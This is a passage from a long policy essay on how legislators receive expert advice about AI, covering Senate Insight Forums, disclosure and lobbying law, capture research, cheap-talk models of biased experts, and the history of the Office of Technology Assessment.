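Elizabeth Warren objected to both the secrecy of the first Insight Forum and the lack of questioning. Schumer and his three co-hosts asked the questions, and other senators could not speak, according to Axios' preview, *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). The other senators could only submit questions in writing. "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Warren told Raw Story as she left. She wanted a hearing instead, where senators can ask "tough questions" and witnesses sometimes testify under oath, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech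 foes in the Senate* (2023).

Josh Hawley refused to attend. He objected that executives would tell senators how to regulate AI "behind closed doors where no one can see", and compared the event to "a giant cocktail party" for large technology companies, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. In the NBC News story, John Thune, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, complained that the format was inefficient because senators had no chance to be heard while committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills.

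Defenders answered part of this criticism. Schumer promised that any bill would still go through the committees, and Bernie Sanders, a critic of large companies, saw no harm in "having a dialogue and listening". But the rule against questions undercut Rounds's reason for closing the doors. More than 60 senators came, by Schumer's count, and all but the hosts had to submit their questions in writing, including any that would reveal what they didn't know.

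In a closed meeting, only the people present can correct an expert's mistake. Schumer told reporters after the first forum that "one person" had called for $32 billion for AI innovation, but didn't say who. The senators' May 2024 roadmap set the same figure as a target for yearly federal spending on non-defence AI. Outsiders could trace the figure because a national commission on AI had published the proposal in 2021. They could not have traced one from a company's internal forecast. Even with the published proposal, they could not tell whether anyone at the forum had asked what the money would buy.

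Secrecy didn't keep the forum out of the news either. Early reports and leaks concentrated on the famous executives, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*, although labour leaders and academics had spoken too, including Deb Raji, a specialist in auditing algorithms. Readers had no transcript to check these partial accounts against.

### What the law requires

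Congress has required the executive branch to open the advice it receives to the public but has largely exempted itself. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, groups that advise the president or federal agencies must generally have a balanced membership, announce their meetings, hold them in public and keep minutes. The act does not impose these duties on groups that advise senators. Senate rules require committees to meet in public unless they vote to close the session for a listed reason, such as national security, but these rules did not cover the Insight Forums because they were not committee meetings.

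The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress. Suppose a company sends the same slides to the Commerce Department and to a senator. A journalist can request the department's copy under the Act but has no right to the senator's. The department may still withhold classified or confidential business material.

Lobbying registers are little help in checking what was said in a private briefing. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations file quarterly reports that list their lobbyists, their spending, the issues and bills they worked on, and which chamber they contacted. The reports don't have to name the legislator, give the date of a meeting or describe what anyone said. The Act also defines a lobbyist narrowly, as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20%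 of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. A chief executive who flies in for a few meetings usually won't meet that definition, and neither will a scientist who isn't paid to attend. Since January 2025, an organisation that uses its own staff has not had to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter.

The UK register, which Parliament created in 2014, is even narrower. It covers consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. García Martínez's meetings with backbench MPs fell outside it both because she worked for the campaign itself and because backbenchers are not ministers. The UK's Freedom of Information Act applies to the House of Commons and the House of Lords as institutions but not to individual members, so a constituent cannot use it to demand an MP's notes of a briefing.

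Scotland's Lobbying Act of 2016 went further than this by covering organisations' own paid staff as well as consultants. It requires them to register conversations with members of the Scottish Parliament held in person or by video. Each public entry lists the member, the date and the purpose of the conversation. The Act exempts phone calls and emails, along with most organisations that have fewer than ten full-time staff. Even so, someone who wants to know which groups met a member about AI can find out more in Edinburgh than in London or Washington.

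### Remedies

A register can show that a meeting took place, but checking what an expert said requires a record of their words. Senator Schumer's office provided part of such a record by publishing participants' written statements, including those from the December 2023 forum on catastrophic risk, which are listed in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

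One statement came from Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology policy think tank, who argued that talk of "God-like AI" misled policymakers. She compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She proposed an institute to develop tests for artificial general intelligence and raise the alarm if anyone built it. Readers can look up her 16 references, question the collider comparison and judge her argument against later events, but they cannot learn whether Yoshua Bengio, who also took part, persuaded her to concede any point.

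Written statements reduce candour only slightly, because experts prepare them in advance and expect people to read them. ControlAI did something similar when García Martínez published her talking points, including the premises of her comparison between AI and other dangerous industries. A reader who thinks AI is unlike a bridge or a medicine can say where the argument fails. But publication is voluntary, and a briefer can leave out the most doubtful claims.

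Publishing an attendance list takes even less effort. It shows who had access and whether one side dominated, though not whether anything said was true, and it keeps the conversation private. If Sanders had published one for his September 2026 session, outsiders would know which senators heard the warnings and could compare their later votes. A list might deter employees who want to report a danger without their company finding out, so it would need an exception for them.

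Delayed transcripts would provide the fullest record. Prat's model supports releasing advice once people can see how it turned out, which might take months for a claim about an existing AI model. A five-year delay like the Fed's would be too long to correct a mistake before Congress voted, but it would let researchers build a track record for each expert. Hansen and colleagues describe a compromise at the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next. In 2015 the Bank agreed to publish transcripts of the second day with an eight-year delay. A legislature could copy this by recording an expert's opening presentation and leaving the questions off the record.

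Transcripts also give people a reason to talk elsewhere. The Fed committee has long largely followed federal open-meeting rules, which limits how much business it can do informally, but members of Congress can invite an executive to their office at any time. If transcripts covered only large forums, the frankest conversations would probably move to office visits, where a rival expert is even less likely to be present.

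Inviting a critic to the briefing, as Schumer did at the forum on catastrophic risk, avoids that problem and lets the critic correct errors before they affect a decision. An ordinary office could more simply send a visitor's slides to an expert who disagrees and ask for a one-page reply. Critics do not settle every argument, and Omaar herself told senators that policymakers cannot know which group of experts is right about the future. But a legislator who has heard both sides at least knows which claims are in dispute.

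The choice of critic matters because a host can pick a weak one. The order of speaking also matters. At the Fed, newcomers conformed most in the part of the meeting that Greenspan opened with his own view, so a senator who has already announced a bill might learn more by letting the experts argue first. Publication of a classified briefing could be decades away, so a critic with a security clearance may be the only check available before legislators have to decide.

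## The case that private access lets interested parties set the agenda

Critics can correct an expert's mistakes in a private briefing only if the host invites them. Some opponents of these briefings therefore worry most about who gets invited. They fear agenda capture, in which an interested group controls which questions legislators consider and which experts they hear. They argue that whoever chooses the experts also determines the questions. A legislator who spends an hour with specialists in cyberattacks will leave with questions about cyberattacks. If nobody from a trade union gets an appointment, the legislator may never ask how AI is affecting wages. The legislator's priorities could be lopsided even if every statement in the meeting were true.

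People who want very different laws make this argument. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched news coverage of large international AI events and found 27 known patterns of corporate influence. The methods resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Because the list comes from news articles, it shows which methods journalists noticed but not how often they worked. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has a similar worry and opposes most new technology law. He argues that lawmakers turn to firms with a stake in the outcome for expertise, and that the resulting rules protect those firms from competitors. He would leave most problems to the courts and to existing law on harm, fraud and contracts.

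*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture doesn't require corruption. It also lists groups outside the AI industry whose income AI threatens, including universities, health care providers, lawyers and media companies. Each has reasons to bring legislators its own experts and list of problems.

### What policy specialists reported

The most detailed evidence on AI companies comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and to people at universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four interviews were with specialists in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.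 They showed each interviewee a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling policymakers that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and salon dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and advisory posts |
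| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of the data used to train models |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside the industry as out of date |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting media events |

The former staffer described how technical briefings can narrow a debate. Companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", the staffer said, where a legislator's office has as little chance as a civilian disputing the army's own statistics. A European policy executive thought influence matters most before anyone has drafted a law, because the first draft sets the framing. Congress was at that stage in 2023, when staffers asked a visiting safety advocate for a draft bill, so campaigners as well as companies can have this early influence.

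Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, as the strongest version of the capture argument claims, although many disliked how much influence it had. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older theory, in which established companies ask for heavy regulation to keep out competitors. These are the opinions of informed outsiders choosing from a prepared list, and company staff might have described the same meetings as education.

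Capture is also hard to identify. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it produces a policy against the public interest, but their interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a meeting and still disagree about whether it led to capture.

Lobbying is easier to count. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and the number of AI lobbyists had risen by 120% in a year. That year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. The balance may have changed since then, and a count of lobbyists cannot show whom legislators believed.

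### Donors and senior officials

Legislators have little time, and critics suspect that money decides who gets some of it. Comparing donors' access with other people's cannot settle this, because donors tend to support legislators who already agree with them and would have met them anyway. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment in the summer of 2013.

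The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In each of 191 districts, about a dozen of the group's members who had given money to political campaigns agreed to attend a meeting. The group then emailed the legislator's scheduler to request half an hour. It called the visitors "active political donors" in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and "concerned constituents" in its emails to the other 127. The requests were otherwise the same.

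| Who was available to meet the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. The member or chief of staff was available in eight of the 64 "donor" offices and three of the 127 others. These numbers are small, but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for members alone is weaker, since a gap that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

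The email did not claim that anyone had given money to the legislator, so a large donor with a personal relationship might get even better access. Some offices may have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. All 191 legislators belonged to one party, and only nine cosponsored the bill during the study, too few to show whether a more senior audience helped. The experiment supports the claim that money improves access, but it doesn't show what access achieves. The advantage isn't limited to companies, since the group that benefited was campaigning for stricter regulation.

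### How much an interested expert can convey

An expert with a known stake in a decision may still have something useful to tell legislators. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such an expert. The expert knows a fact that the decision-maker does not, and can say anything about it without penalty. The decision-maker hears the message and then chooses an action that affects them both.

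In the standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, here the severity of an AI risk, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants the strictness of the rules to equal the severity of the risk, so a severity of 0.4 calls for a strictness of 0.4. The expert, say a safety campaigner, wants rules that are stricter by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference in strictness between the rules it wanted and the rules it got.

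Suppose the bias is 0.05. If the legislator believed exact figures, a campaigner who knew the severity was 0.4 would report 0.45. A legislator who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the campaigner would report 0.5, and the exaggeration would keep growing. Rough statements can still be believed, because a false one would move the policy further than the campaigner wants.

The campaigner can credibly report which of several ranges the severity falls in, and the legislator then sets the strictness of the rules at the midpoint of that range. When the severity is at the border between two ranges, the campaigner must find both policies equally good, so the strictness the campaigner wants there (the border plus the bias) must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.2 in this case. Three ranges with lengths of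 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the scale, as the following table shows. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) gives the general derivation.

| The campaigner's report | True severity | Strictness the legislator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A campaigner who knows that the severity is 0.4 wants a strictness of 0.45. Reporting "medium" produces a strictness of 0.3 and reporting "high" produces 0.733, which is further from 0.45, so the campaigner tells the truth. A fourth range will not fit, because the four lengths would add up to more than 1.2 and the whole scale has a length of 1. With a bias of 0.25, each range would have to be longer than the one below it by a full 1, so only one range fits and the expert can convey nothing.

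Mild bias is therefore quite a small problem in this model. The three reports cut the legislator's average squared error by about four fifths compared with no advice. That figure is a best case, because the legislator may instead ignore the expert, who then has no reason to say anything meaningful.

Experts are also most informative when they report something they would prefer not to be true. A campaigner's "low" is precise, while "high" covers more than half the scale. For a company that wants rules 0.05 laxer than the legislator does, the borders move to 0.533 and 0.867, so its "low" is vague and its "high" is precise.

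### When a second expert helps

Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert who also knows the truth and speaks after hearing the first. If both are biased in the same direction, the legislator does no better by consulting both than by consulting only the less biased one. In one of their examples, a legislator who gave weight to both had about three times the average squared error of one who consulted only the less biased expert. By this logic, hearing from several executives who all want lighter rules helps a legislator no more than hearing from the most moderate of them, and the same goes for campaigners who all want stricter rules.

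Experts with opposite biases can deter each other from misreporting. Suppose a company speaks first and the campaigner with a bias of 0.05 speaks second. The legislator adopts the campaigner's figure if it is at least 0.1 higher than the company's, and otherwise adopts the company's. If the true severity is 0.3 and the company reports it, the campaigner would like 0.35 but can get only 0.4 or more, which is no better for the campaigner than 0.3, and so accepts the company's figure. If the company instead reports 0.25, the campaigner can propose 0.35 and get it, which leaves the company with stricter rules than if it had told the truth.

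This arrangement reveals the exact severity when severity is below 0.9. Above that, too little of the scale remains for the campaigner's threat to work. The gain is larger when the campaigner's bias is 0.25. This campaigner could convey nothing alone, but as the second speaker brings out the exact truth for any severity below 0.5. Two extremists, each with a bias of at least 0.5, are still useless. Krishna and Morgan (2001) showed in the published version of the paper that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal the truth in every case.

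Separate office visits don't provide this discipline, because the campaigner never hears the company's figure. In *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, Bourjade and Jullien (2010) studied biased experts who also care about their reputations. They found that adding a second expert makes the first more truthful if the reports are public and less truthful if they are secret.

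In the models, the experts know the truth and the legislator knows how biased each of them is. Nobody knows the truth about superintelligence precisely, and a legislator who hasn't learned who funds a visitor can't correct for the funder's interests. The question is also fixed in the models. An opposing expert is a good defence against slanted answers but does little to prevent agenda capture. For example, a company and a campaigner could argue about superintelligence in front of a senator for an hour without either of them mentioning biased hiring software.

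### The charge against the companies

Critics accuse AI companies of using private access to weaken regulation. Politico reported in 2024 on a loose lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would help China.

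By 2024, both leaders of the House AI Task Force sounded relaxed about frontier models. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, had said in 2023 that such models left him "freaked out" and had called for regulation, but a year later he wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licences for frontier models "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now doubted the most serious warnings.

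The sequence fits the capture argument, but it has other explanations. Any legislator should ask Lieu's question before voting for a law, and the advocates of licensing had a year to answer it. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and could have reached his view without IBM's help. The industry was also divided, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had publicly asked senators for regulation in 2023. With no record of the meetings, outsiders can't tell whether the two men heard a better argument or just the same one more often.

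By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their own models were dangerous and asking for regulation and independent tests before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, asked what the companies stood to gain. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing dangers, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. In Hürriyet Daily News' version of the story, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said the companies were using safety to justify building "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors.

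Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, well before its share sale. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than any speech, because stopping training requires a sacrifice that talking does not. The pause could still have a commercial motive, since investors may also like a company that looks careful.

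Under Crawford and Sobel's model, how much weight legislators should give the companies' warnings depends on which way the companies are biased. If regulation would cost them money, their warnings go against their own interest and deserve more weight than their reassurances. If Rolfes is right that regulation would protect them from competitors, legislators should discount the warnings as they would a campaigner's. The details of a proposal help to show which applies. For example, a rule that only the largest developers have to follow does little to protect them from smaller competitors.

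Private meetings make AI companies' motives harder to judge. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many firms which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A legislator who has heard both messages can compare them, but voters hear only the public one.

### The charge against the philanthropies

Philanthropies that worry about human extinction face a similar accusation. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics said this network drew Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They also noted the foundation's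 ties to leading AI companies, which might gain from the licensing rules that some in the network favoured.

A fellow can influence an agenda more than a visitor can, because a fellow works in the office every day, helps decide which visitors to see and explains afterwards what the visitors meant. Defenders of Horizon replied that it was independent of its funder and did not promote particular policies.

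They can also point out that the funding was disclosed. Disclosure helps, since a legislator who knows where a fellow's salary comes from can allow for it, as the models require. It helps people outside the office less, because they see a congressional aide and have no reason to ask who pays. Most of the specialists Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would restrain industry, and their doubts apply equally to foundations.

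Another defence is that the foundation serves the public interest and has no product to sell. That removes one source of bias, but in Crawford and Sobel's model bias is any difference between what the expert wants and what the legislator wants, and conviction can create one as easily as money. An expert who gives a small chance of extinction far more weight than voters do has a reason to slant the advice, even if they are sincere. A funder also doesn't have to change anyone's mind. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies often support people who already agree with them, and a foundation that funds people who share its worries does much the same.

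Supporters also say that the industry is far stronger, and the 2023 lobbying figures support this, though being outspent does not make a group's account of the risks correct. Politico reported later in 2023 that Google and Microsoft were among the funders of other AI fellows in Congress. The former staffer thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme kinds of regulation, an effect that could be seen as capture or competence, depending on one's view of the industry.

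Research on capture has funders too. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the interview study. The study examined harmful influence by companies only, so it cannot show whether companies or philanthropies had more sway over Congress. Advisers with more formal rules face the same problem. The National Academies, for example, screen committee members for conflicts of interest.

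There is little evidence that attention to extinction risk crowds out present harms, though the claim is plausible because legislative offices have limited time to divide between topics such as superintelligence and surveillance. Only one of the nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. In Britain, García Martínez thought that public anger about sexualised deepfakes, a present harm, had made parliamentarians more willing to sign ControlAI's statement on extinction, so attention to one danger may sometimes increase attention to another.

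### Public comments as a comparison

US federal agencies also take advice openly. Before making a rule, an agency generally publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone and has to consider them. If companies dominate AI policy because they have more information, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses offered less evidence overall. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

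Citations are an imperfect measure of information. A regulator might learn more from a company's unpublished test results than from 20 academic papers. A small cluster of organisations also accounted for over half of the cases in which commenters cited their own work. The researchers excluded more than 10,000 very short comments, most from individuals, so the results describe organised groups better than ordinary citizens. Companies may save their best material for private meetings, or they may not have much more to offer. Finding out which would require the slides and notes from those meetings.

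Even in public rulemaking, better evidence doesn't guarantee more influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. But anyone can compare the comments with the final rule, and agencies must consider what critics submit. A legislator has no duty to consider a critic's reply to a private briefing, and the critic may never learn that the briefing took place.

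## The Office of Technology Assessment: advisers employed by the legislature

Some critics of private briefings want legislators to get more of their advice from experts the legislature employs. These advisers have no product to sell and can tell members what a visiting executive or campaigner left out.

Members of Congress made this argument long before AI was an issue. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees judging a research programme had to rely on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Nine years later Charles Mosher, a Republican in the House, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by experts from the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes both men. Congress created the agency in 1972 and closed it in 1995.

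The staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had no commercial stake in the technologies they studied, but they depended on legislators for their budget. An office like this can give advice only as long as legislators keep funding it, even when some of them dislike its findings.

### How a study worked

A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also order one, as could the director after consulting the board. The board had six senators and six House members, split evenly between the parties, and its chair alternated between the two chambers.

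*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) gives the most detailed account of the later steps. Michael Warner wrote it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and suspected some of the office's staff of political bias. He counted 15 stages, beginning with talks between OTA and committee staff about what the committee needed. OTA often suggested the topic itself, and a Senate aide told Warner that it was continually "lobbying" legislators to request studies. Board meetings averaged less than an hour because aides had usually settled disagreements beforehand. In-house advisers can therefore influence an agenda much as visiting experts can, although at OTA legislators from both parties had a vote on each full study.

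After the board approved a topic, a small team took charge, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. The team hired experts from universities and industry to do large parts of the work, and convened an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of labour, industry and consumer groups. The panel usually met three times to criticise the work, and its members could hear and challenge one another's claims.

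As many as 75 to 100 outside reviewers might then comment on a draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, and neither the reviewers nor the panel could veto the draft, but the team had to send the director a memo listing the main objections and its replies. The board received the same memo with the final draft and took about two weeks to decide whether to release the report. A full study took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000 on average. It set out options for Congress without recommending any.

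OTA also gave private briefings during its studies. Staff spoke to members and their aides, held workshops and wrote short memoranda. Any member could ask for a briefing without going through the board. A legislator who doubted something in a briefing could often check it later against a published report that outside experts had reviewed.

The office was small for its workload. Congress gave it $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million (about $33 million in 2019 prices) in 1995. From 1985 the law capped its staff at 143, though counts that probably included contractors reached 210 in 1993. The Congressional Research Service puts the office's lifetime output at about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. In the mid-1980s the office completed 15 to 20 full studies a year.

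### Why neutrality helped the office survive

OTA gained its reputation for neutrality over time, as Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) recounts. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Critics on the left called it a rubber stamp for the White House. John Gibbons, a physicist who became director in 1979, steered it away from such quarrels. By 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, judged it "highly credible" to members of both parties, largely because it avoided firm positions on policy.

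In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber explained this neutrality as a survival strategy. An expert who works for a president has one employer with a settled policy, and gains by supporting it. OTA worked for two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees with competing aims, so taking sides in a dispute would please some of the people who controlled its budget and anger others. Its safest course was to give all of them useful information and leave the choice to them.

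Bimber's theory requires experts to answer to people who disagree with one another, not to be unusually fair-minded themselves. If he is right, a technical adviser employed by one senator will tend to drift towards that senator's views, while the same person employed by a board from both parties will have reason to avoid taking sides. OTA's early troubles fit the theory, since its critics attacked it hardest when one senator seemed to control it. But OTA is a single agency, and Gibbons's personal skill could explain some of its later improvement.

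Neutrality also left OTA without strong allies. Bimber observed that Congress had given it a less formal place in lawmaking than it gave its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, estimates the cost of bills as a routine part of the process, but Congress could pass any technology bill without consulting OTA. *Cato Unbound* concluded that this made the office an easy target when cuts came.

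### The missile defence paper of 1984

OTA's neutrality was hardest to maintain when its findings contradicted a president. On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for research towards a defence that could remove the threat of nuclear missiles. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected Congress to ask about it, and paid $29,700 to Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked at OTA and later became Barack Obama's secretary of defence, to study whether weapons in space could stop a Soviet attack.

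Republican Larry Pressler and Democrat Paul Tsongas of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish Carter's findings before a hearing in April 1984. OTA published them as *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984), a background paper rather than a full study, so the board did not have to approve it. The fee was $300 below the amount the director could spend without the board's permission.

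Carter had full access to the government's secret studies, and according to Warner he held a higher security clearance than any legislator's personal aide. He still found he could describe the subject adequately in an unclassified paper. The important features of the proposed weapons followed from well-known physics, and the designs were still too vague for secret details to matter.

He concentrated on the first minutes of a missile's flight, while its engines are burning. The missile is then a hot, visible target that still carries all its warheads. Later it may release ten warheads, along with decoys. The Soviet SS-18 missile burned for about five minutes, giving a defender some time to hit it with a laser or particle beam. But studies for the Defense Department had found that engineers could build a missile that burned out in less than one minute if it carried a quarter less weight. It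 would also finish burning inside the atmosphere, which some beams cannot penetrate. The Soviet Union could therefore make a very expensive defence much less effective by changing its rockets.

Soviet forces could also attack the defending satellites, add decoys or deliver nuclear weapons by bomber and cruise missile. A few warheads could destroy a city, so it would be a disaster if even a small share got through. Carter concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was "so remote" that it should not be the basis for public expectations or national policy. He did not reject weaker defences, which might protect American missiles or complicate a limited attack. He wrote that their value depended on their purpose and side effects.

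Pressler released the paper on 24 April, a day after OTA sent it to the board. Gibbons read large parts of it aloud at the hearing on 25 April. Many commentators then treated one contractor's paper as OTA's official verdict.

On 4 June William Taft, the deputy secretary of defence, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper. The Defense Department alleged that it contained "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Critics at the Strategic Defense Initiative's office and at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory wrote technical objections, as did three prominent scientists, among them Robert Jastrow. Gibbons sent the paper and the department's criticisms to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate whose work led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired air force general; and William Perry, a former under-secretary of defence. All three praised the paper and advised him to keep it in print,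 which he did.

Warner called all three reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence, but gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed Reagan's programme. He also reported that critics had found serious technical errors, but did not describe any. His complaint about procedure is stronger. Gibbons chose the reviewers of his own agency's work, and they gave their verdicts by telephone. The paper had also skipped the board's review, and OTA's advisory council told Gibbons not to publish anything similarly flawed again.

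Critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. OTA had shown a draft to an army official, who warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices, but OTA did not seek formal clearance from those offices. Senator Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. The Defense Department was reportedly reluctant to request an FBI inquiry because it would have had to identify the secret passages in public. OTA and the department then began to draft a standard clearance procedure.

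Carter's main judgement has held up. A longer OTA study in 1988 found that the planned system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) said that five years of research had shown only that comprehensive defences would not be available in the foreseeable future. Herbert York had been the Pentagon's first director of defence research, but he and Lakoff opposed the programme and relied heavily on Carter's paper, so their book is not independent confirmation. Better evidence is that the government reduced its aim in 1991 to stopping limited strikes, and that nobody has since built a shield that could stop a massed nuclear attack.

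Carter had set a demanding standard, and correctly judging that a perfect defence is out of reach is easier than predicting how well a partial one will work. Still, he told Congress something that the officials running the programme had little reason to volunteer. Because OTA published his reasoning, the Pentagon could dispute it and later readers could check it. The balanced panel and the board's review did not contribute to this success, since the paper had neither.

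The episode probably lost OTA goodwill among Republicans. In March 1984, a month before the paper came out, Ted Stevens, the Republican vice-chairman of OTA's board, warned that taking up such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms accused OTA of being obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House as a Democrat, replied years afterwards that OTA saw the technology would not work as claimed, "so they said so".

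### The criticisms and the closure

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled waits of 18 months or more. At that pace, a study that began when OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would appear in early 2028, long after the Senate's first round of talks on a safety bill had stalled.

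OTA's defenders pointed to its briefings, memoranda and testimony, which members could get sooner than full reports. An office that had been studying AI agents for a year could have briefed senators within days of the break-in. This defence is reasonable, but such a briefing would have lacked the outside review that made the full reports trustworthy. Members also disagreed about what they wanted from OTA. Some accused the first director of producing too many short analyses, while others accused his successor of neglecting committees to pursue long-range studies.

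Accusations of political bias went beyond missile defence. Republicans controlled the Senate from 1981 to 1987, but Democrats held the House for almost all of OTA's existence, and some suspicion remained that the office served the majority, even though its board had equal numbers from each party. Warner nevertheless judged its quality controls as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies. Richard Sclove, who wanted ordinary citizens to take part in technology assessment, made a more basic objection. He argued that nobody can study a technology's effects without first deciding which effects matter, so a claim of objectivity hides a choice of values. An advisory panel can expose such choices, but they remain value judgements. In a study of frontier models, for example, OTA would have had to decide how much space to give to lost jobs and how much to human extinction.

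In 1995 the new Republican majority relied mainly on a third argument, that OTA duplicated the work of others. Ron Packard, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, named the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) and the National Academies as alternatives. He also told the House, "I admit OTA has done a good job". Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, replied that the GAO employed auditors rather than scientists and that the research service was already busy answering members' requests.

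Some Republicans tried to save part of the office. Amo Houghton proposed to cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a transfer, but the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the final law provided only enough money to close OTA. The Republicans had promised to shrink the legislative branch, and they also cut many House committee staff to do so. That promise explains the closure better than any single report does, though resentment over missile defence may have made OTA an easier choice.

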